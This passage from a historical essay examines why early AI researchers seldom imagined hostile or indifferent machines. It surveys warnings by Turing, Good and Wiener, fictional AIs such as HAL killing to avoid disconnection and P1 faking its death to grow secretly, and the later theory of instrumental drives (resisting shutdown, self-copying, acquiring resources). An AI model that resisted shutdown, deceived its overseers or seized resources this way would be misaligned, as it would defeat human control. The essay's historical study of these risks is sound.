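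Competition could also force the handover. In 1966 Cade, another writer on Muehlhauser's timeline, argued that any country that built a superhuman machine would want its advice on national policy. A government that restricted the machine's information would get worse advice, while one that didn't would in effect surrender control to the machine. Countries that held back would be dominated by those that did not, until a single authority ruled the earth. Cade's account doesn't depend on the machine's goals, but it assumes that machines would govern well enough to give their countries an advantage, which a machine could do without treating the inhabitants well.

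### Machines that hate people

Malicious machines appeared mostly in fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), manufactured workers revolt and kill every human except one. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) hates humanity so much that it keeps five people alive to torture them.

Many of the other famous examples are less clear. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The computer joins its Soviet counterpart, much as Good's oracles were to do, and uses the weapons to make people obey. It is hostile by the definition used here because it means to dominate, but it also wants to abolish war, which is roughly what its makers wanted. Wilks calls HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001*, malign, but in Arthur C. Clarke's novel HAL goes wrong because it is ordered to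 hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and it kills to avoid disconnection. The program in Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) comes nearest to Good's warning. It spreads by breaking into other computers, develops the aims of preserving itself and gaining resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret.

According to *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, domination by machines was perhaps not the main concern of science fiction writers, though it might still disturb the public. A newspaper editorial had reassured uneasy readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

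In the epilogue to *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who worked on AI, discussed cruelty to robots, and so how people would treat intelligent machines. This has some bearing on hostility, because a robot whose owners made it suffer would have a reason to hate them that neither Samuel's checkers program nor Good's machine had. Čapek's robots, whose makers sold them as cheap labor, have at least some cause for grievance.

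### Sorting the warnings

The table excludes fiction and groups the warnings by the machine's goals. In 1974 Lukasiewicz, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, repeated Good's opening sentence but inserted the word "may", and he added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant.

| Warning | What goes wrong | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outstrip people and take control | Aims not stated |
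| Good, 1959 | Machines lack the aim of serving people | Indifferent, by implication |
| Wiener, 1960 | A machine wins a war on points and ruins the country | Misdirected |
| Johnson and Kobler, 1962 | People accept a partial answer as a decision | Misdirected |
| Neisser, 1963 | A program with few aims makes social decisions | Misdirected, and partly indifferent |
| Good, 1965 | The machine is not docile | Aims not stated |
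| Cade, 1966 | Competing countries hand policy to machines | Aims not stated |
| Good, 1970 | A machine makes sure nobody can switch it off | Probably indifferent |
| Minsky, 1970 | A computer overrules its test for human value | Indifferent |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | People become redundant | Indifferent |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Computers do work that calls for understanding people | Misdirected |

Wiener's warning, the best known, concerned misdirected machines, but only four of the other eleven did. Those four are mainly about the computers of the time or the next ones people might build. Someone who worries about a real program can compare the goal its programmer wrote with the result people wanted. Writers who imagined far more capable machines had no written goal to examine, and they either left the machines' aims unspecified or supposed that those aims had no place for people.

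The count is rough. Muehlhauser calls his timeline incomplete, and he was looking for ideas about catastrophe, so he would have missed modest complaints about payroll programs. A wider search would probably find more misdirected machines, but it would be less likely to find many hostile ones, since this list has none.

Capable machines with aims of their own were also rare. Fredkin's Sam and George have independent goals and no use for their visitor, but Fredkin did not offer them as a warning. Minsky describes in a sentence or two a computer that overrules its test. Only Good, in 1970, described such a machine's actions step by step. Good was a statistician, and Minsky was the only person in the table who ran an AI laboratory.

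## Why did AI researchers rarely picture hostile or indifferent machines?

Hardly any AI researcher of the period explained why he left dangerous machines out of his picture of the future, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they argued about instead. There is good evidence that critics kept the founders busy defending the claim that intelligent machines were possible at all, and that the public worried mainly about jobs. IBM certainly played down thinking machines, but most of the founders didn't work there. Researchers may also have expected a clever machine to be wise, but the evidence for this is largely their silence.

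### Fear as superstition

In "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", a 1960 paper that also appeared in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, Paul Armer, a computer specialist at RAND, tried to improve the climate for research. He did not expect to convert people who denied that machines could think, but he hoped they would tolerate the attempt. Among the negative arguments he answered were that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it, and what he called the argument of invidious comparison, which sets a machine against the very best people. By that standard, a chess program isn't intelligent if a master can beat it, even though the master can also beat nearly everybody else. Armer preferred to treat intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so that a machine could be ahead of people on one and far behind on another.

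These arguments are about what a machine can do. Someone could win or lose them without ever mentioning what the machine would aim at.

Turing had drawn up a longer list in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). His nine objections range from the soul to extrasensory perception, and only one is about consequences. This "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. The argument fails because dreadful things do happen. Turing attributed the fear to people's wish to feel superior, so he could joke that those who held it needed consolation more than refutation, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. A year later he told radio listeners to expect machines to take control.

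Researchers had some reason to treat fear of machines as superstition. In a footnote, Burck wrote that many of them shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it stirred up people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. Samuel told Wiener that a machine was not a genie. Wiener had not said it was, but he did like to illustrate his warnings with fairy tales, and he later used the word "golem" in a book title.

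Some researchers thought some fears of machines were irrational. Samuel seems to have dismissed sensible fears along with the irrational ones, but Good and Minsky did not.

### What IBM told its customers

In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley called his popular book on computers *Giant Brains*, and a few years later *Collier's* magazine asked whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers. According to Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, IBM began in the early 1950s to reassure people that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs. He counts the company's help with the 1957 film *Desk Set* as part of that campaign. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer into a broadcasting company's reference library, where Katharine Hepburn and her staff expect to lose their jobs. When a technician asks about the island of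 "Curfew" instead of Corfu, the machine malfunctions, and a bobby pin fixes it. Wiener worried about people giving machines the wrong instructions, but in the film such a mistake is funny because nothing important depends on the answer.

McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, repeats a story she first heard from Samuel. Thomas Watson Sr., who ran IBM, supposedly feared that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. Samuel knew the company well, but his account of Watson's thinking is second-hand. If Watson started a policy of avoiding such talk, it apparently outlived him. He died in 1956, but McCorduck remembered full-page advertisements from about 1981 assuring the public that computers were only big dumb machines. In 1983 a legislative assistant in Washington told her that IBM would back large government spending on new computers on condition that nobody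 called them AI machines.

That April she met Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research, at a cocktail party. He denied that the company had any bias against AI, and she learned the same evening that he had given a talk ten years earlier calling AI the wave of the future. She came to think he was right about IBM's research, even though its advertisements told customers there was no such thing as an intelligent machine.

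IBM's policy only partly explains why the dangers were missing, though. It gave employees a reason to avoid talking about thinking machines at all, but it doesn't explain why people who did talk about them left out the risk. IBM also didn't enforce the policy very strictly. Good's 1959 remark about the extermination of the human race appeared in an IBM research report, and Samuel, an IBM employee, predicted machines that would outdo people at most mental work. The founders at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie had no customers to reassure. They might have hesitated to tell their sponsors that success could be a disaster, but Minsky said he had warned the Pentagon repeatedly.

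By 1982 the reassurance had spread well beyond IBM, according to Time's *The Mind in the Machine*. The essay said that computer scientists were mainly the ones "trying to reassure everybody" that a machine could never be as intelligent as its maker. They did so partly to let people who had grown up without computers feel that they still had a safe place in the modern world, and partly, in the essayist's opinion, because the reassurance was true. This describes Samuel quite well, since he had insisted that man must be smarter than the machine, but not Minsky, Simon or Moravec, who had all told the public nearly the opposite.

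### The argument about jobs

Burck grouped the public's fears of the computer into three kinds. One was mass unemployment, which he said worried columnists and commentators. Another was that machines would become so intelligent and creative that most people would be left with a humiliatingly inferior place in the world. The third was that people would hand moral and social decisions to machines. He did not include the fear that a machine would harm people in pursuit of its own aims, although he had opened the article with Frankenstein's monster.

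The jobs debate already had its own literature. Michael (1962) coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation* to cover both automation and computers. He expected that within twenty years machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees "who are supposed to 'use their minds.'" He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning at length, agreed with it, and wrote that such devices had implications for the "enslavement of mankind". But he then moved on to blue-collar workers, middle managers, untrained adolescents and how four classes of people would use extra leisure.

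Michael therefore knew Wiener's warning but focused mostly on other things. This was reasonable for someone writing about the next twenty years, because in 1962 a factory could lay people off but no machine could enslave them.

Two years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. It estimated that more than eight million Americans wanted work but had none, about twice the official number, and proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right. The committee sent its memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March, with copies to the leaders of both houses of Congress and the Secretary of Labor. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records hearings that July on a national commission on automation.

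The committee used the same post-office box in Santa Barbara as Michael's publisher, the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, so the two documents are not independent samples of public opinion. The White House reply and the Senate hearings suggest, however, that people outside Santa Barbara were worried too. The other two revolutions in the committee's title were in weapons and human rights. The committee treated nuclear weapons and computers as separate revolutions, whereas Wiener had been most afraid of what might happen if somebody connected them.

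Researchers mostly answered the questions people were asking. Simon's best-known writing on life with machines is about employment, and so is much of what Samuel wrote to calm people in 1962. The focus on employment also drew attention away from the machines' aims. An employer will replace a clerk with a computer only if the computer does what the employer wants, so the people most afraid for their jobs assumed the machines would be obedient.

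Worry about jobs explains why researchers neglected hostile or indifferent machines much better for the 1960s than for later years. Unemployment had fallen by 1966, and the argument over jobs lost some of its urgency. If worry about jobs had been crowding out the other danger, we would expect researchers to discuss that danger more once the worry eased. Minsky did in 1970, at least in a magazine interview. Moravec, writing in the later 1970s, forecast the end of human dominance but still wrote very little about what the machines would want.

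### Arguing about whether it could be done

Good (1962) recalled that when Turing published his 1950 paper, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. Speakers at conferences kept repeating that a computer would do only what it was programmed to do, except when it went wrong. Good allowed that this cliché was useful for explaining the computers of the day, and added that they went wrong very often but never did anything intelligent as a result.

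The best evidence of this dispute's effect on the field is a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher who attacked AI in papers of 1965 and 1967. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) reduced the attack to three claims, all about ability: machines are limited in principle, the field had stagnated after its early successes, and the limit lay not far beyond what programs could already do. Dreyfus had even argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert answered that this was a routine engineering problem on which existentialist philosophy had no bearing. He also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

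Papert sympathized with people who feared what machines would do to their society and its values, and wrote that robots like Isaac Asimov's would bring grave social and psychological problems. He would have liked to write an essay about how people and machines could fit into one system of thought, but he felt a more direct duty to answer Dreyfus first. He also warned his readers not to slide from asking whether mechanical chess champions and secretaries were possible to asking whether they would "relate to us as people do", as he had often noticed people doing in discussion.

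Papert came closer than any other researcher of the period to saying why he had left the subject alone. He knew there was a question about how machines would treat people, and set it aside to keep an argument about feasibility in order. This evidence is limited, because he marked the memo as a draft that was not for distribution, and the essay he never wrote might not have been about danger. Two years later, according to *Life*, he shared Minsky's worry about control. So the quarrel with Dreyfus probably affected what Papert wrote more than what he believed.

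Dreyfus had no reason to discuss the aims of machines he thought impossible. His opponents also had a reason to avoid the subject, though none of them seems to have admitted it. They were still trying to persuade people that such machines could be built, and had little to gain by adding that the machines might kill people. By 1976 the debate was no longer only about feasibility, but the moral dispute between Weizenbaum and McCarthy was about therapy and human dignity, not about what a superhuman machine would do.

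### Did they expect intelligence to bring good judgment?

Anyone who believes that a cleverer machine will also be wiser has no need to ask about its aims. Few texts state this belief plainly. The clearest statement from the period comes from Burck, a journalist, who remarked that a machine with more brainpower than people would also have better judgment. McCorduck admitted that she and most of the field had once thought of intelligence as a kind of virtue, but she did so in 2019.

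Burck also described a slightly different belief that may have been more common. Some people in the field saw no point in giving machines human motives, because a machine's great merit was to think single-mindedly, "untainted by irrelevant emotions and obscure and even immoral drives". On this view, people behave badly because of their passions, so a machine without passions won't. This is partly right, since a computer that awards mortgages won't reject an applicant out of a personal grudge. But a good deal of decent behavior depends on pity, which the computer also lacks.

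In her memoir, McCorduck considered the objection that machines that don't think like us may not share our values. She agreed that they might not, but replied that many humans wouldn't recognize "our" values either. People do disagree, but even two voters who differ on every ballot question would both flee a burning building. The objection is about whether a machine would share such basic values, which people rarely argue over.

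Good, Fredkin and Simon clearly did not assume that intelligence brings benevolence, since all three treated a machine's purposes as a separate question from its intelligence. Others may have said nothing because they did assume it or because they never thought about it, and we can't tell which from their silence.

### Programs too weak to fear

The programs themselves were also hard to fear. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge, whom Burck quotes, compared AI researchers to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs and made boats of paper. The pioneers did not know how thick the trees or how wide the rivers would be, but they had not seen a river of molten lava, which would have shown at once that their tools were useless. Even the lava in this comparison is a danger to the project and not to anyone back home.

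Researchers who spent their days getting programs to prove simple theorems had good reason to think that dangerous programs were far away. None of their programs had aims outside its task. Yet the same researchers forecast world-champion chess programs or general intelligence within a few decades. They imagined programs becoming far more skilled, but seldom asked what would happen to the programs' goals.

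### Two ideas that came later

One reason may be that early researchers lacked a general account of how goals and intelligence are related. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). One of its two claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at working out how to achieve a goal, so a machine could be brilliant at finding ways to make paper clips without ever checking whether the world needed them. Samuel's give-away checkers was a small example of this.

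Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object, in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), that the argument for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. A machine needs general intelligence to outdo people at everything, but the orthogonality thesis is about the narrower skill of finding means. A generally intelligent machine could also think about which goals are worth having, as people do. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes a superhuman machine would only look for ways to reach the goals it was given. But the machine might still reach conclusions people would dislike, because it would have to judge its goals by some standard, and that standard might be as odd as the goals.

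Bostrom's other claim is that many different final goals call for the same subgoals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, had argued this four years earlier in "The Basic AI Drives". His opening example was a robot built to play chess, which sounds harmless. Without special precautions, he argued, a sufficiently advanced one would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It would break into other machines and copy itself, and would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because more computing power means better chess. Bostrom's list of such subgoals was similar:

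- staying in existence;
- keeping its present final goals;
- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

The reasoning requires no malice. It is the same means-ends analysis that led the parent to phone about the battery, but with a far longer table of operators.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He found that a rational agent with randomly picked desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. But nobody will pick a real machine's desires at random, and a company that trains a machine to pursue long and ambitious tasks may be choosing the desires for which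 resources are most useful. The attack on Hugging Face is a clear example of the pattern, though it can't show how general the pattern is.

Earlier researchers' silence is only partly explained by the fact that nobody had yet stated these ideas. Good came close to the second in 1970 with his machine that chose its operators, and he needed no new mathematics to do it. But he told it as a story about one machine. Without a general reason to expect such behavior, a researcher who had concluded that computers could not feel malice might reasonably think that he had dealt with the danger.
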